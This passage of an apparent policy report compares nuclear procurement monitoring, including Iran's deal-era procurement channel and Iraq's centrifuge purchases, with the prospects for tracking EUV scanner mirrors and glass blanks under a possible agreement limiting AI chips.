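Under the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, any country that wanted to sell Iran certain nuclear or dual-use goods had to submit a proposal to the Security Council. A working group of the countries in the agreement, including Iran, reviewed each proposal. This procurement channel was meant to allow lawful trade while making any sale of listed goods outside it a violation, whatever the buyer planned to do with them.

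The Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel received only about one proposal a month. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* counts 16 submissions, approved or not, between January 2016, when the agreement took effect, and mid-June 2017. Officials from several governments told the institute that the channel had been difficult to set up.

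The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and the working group continued without it. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025) reports that the group had met 99 times by May 2025 but had no proposals to review in the preceding six months. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) reports that no proposals arrived in the second half of 2025 either, although the Council received six notices of nuclear activities that the agreement allowed.

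The same UN report cites IAEA findings that Iran had far exceeded the agreement's limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium. The IAEA learned this from its inspections in Iran, not from the channel. A country that openly breaks an agreement has little reason to ask permission for a purchase, so the lack of proposals was not evidence that Iran had stopped buying.

The channel also depended on an agreement that did not last. In August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process for restoring earlier UN sanctions, which they say are now back in force. China, Russia and Iran reject this and say the underlying resolution expired on 18 October. Either way, the channel has ended. Monitoring of glass and mirrors under a chip agreement could end just as abruptly, leaving inspectors with records only up to the day it stopped.

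### Centrifuge parts and scanner optics compared

Purchases alone exposed none of these nuclear programs. They became useful evidence when a defector, a spy or an inspector gave someone a reason to examine them. The same seems true so far of China's lithography projects, which became public mainly because people talked about them. But scanner optics differ from centrifuge parts in ways that could make a purchase more or less likely to arouse suspicion.

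| | Centrifuge parts | Scanner optics | Easier to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | many engineering, metal and electronics companies | one maker of production mirrors, a few others with similar skills, at least six glassmakers | scanner optics |
| Number of items | about 1 million for 10,000 centrifuges | about 200 mirrors and 600 blanks for 20 scanners | finished mirrors, because officials could track each one |
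| Ordinary trade | large for aluminium and magnets, small for rotors | almost none for finished mirrors, substantial for glass | finished mirrors, but not glass |
| Older or cruder route | EMIS | DUV machines, or slower and simpler EUV machines | neither |
| Duty to report | binding on all states for Iraq from 1996, otherwise mainly national licences | national licences for scanner mirrors, generally none for blanks | centrifuge parts |
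| Inspection after an alert | possible under IAEA agreements, and at any site in Iraq after 1991 | no international right today | centrifuge parts |

The biggest advantage in monitoring mirrors is that so few companies make them. Khan's network could give drawings to an ordinary engineering company and get usable centrifuge parts back, but an ordinary optics company cannot polish a projection mirror to within 0.09 nm. A middleman would have to approach one of a few experienced companies, any of which would recognise the drawing. This advantage applies to finished mirrors and to help with measuring them, but much less to coatings or mirror mounts, which many more companies can make.

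Glass is harder to watch than most of what Iraq bought. The blanks for 20 scanners would weigh about 4 tonnes, compared with 5,600 tonnes of iron for Iraq's magnets. If nobody questioned the iron, so little telescope glass is unlikely to stand out by quantity. A small program also places fewer orders, and one in a country with its own glassmaker, such as China, may place none abroad.

Iraq's choice of EMIS suggests that a program that knows which purchases attract attention may choose a cruder method that avoids them. For a chipmaker, the obvious alternative to EUV is DUV lithography. Monitoring EUV optics closely could therefore make an EUV program less attractive without reducing the number of advanced chips a country makes.

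But a crude EUV scanner is less dangerous than a crude enrichment plant. Tarmiya would have been slow and expensive, but one or two bombs a year would have changed the regional balance of power. A nuclear program can therefore stop buying once it has a small plant that works. A secret scanner program has to keep buying, because a single slow scanner would barely undermine a limit on AI chips.

The legal position is worse for optics than for nuclear goods. The IAEA collects reports of refused orders for nuclear goods, but no international office does this for mirrors or glass. A glassmaker that receives a strange enquiry for an unlisted blank may have no duty to report it. Governments could copy the IAEA's voluntary scheme without a treaty, and they would need to persuade perhaps a dozen companies to join. The Chinese and Russian glassmakers would be the least likely to do so.

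The largest gap is the lack of a right to inspect. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors could follow an undeclared import to the building that housed it. An official who becomes suspicious of a glass order today can refuse a licence if one is required, or ask the buyer's government for an explanation, but has no right to enter the workshop. An AI agreement could create that right, but someone would also have to use it. Before 1991 the IAEA had the authority to demand special inspections of suspicious sites, but Davis and Kay write that it had never done so.
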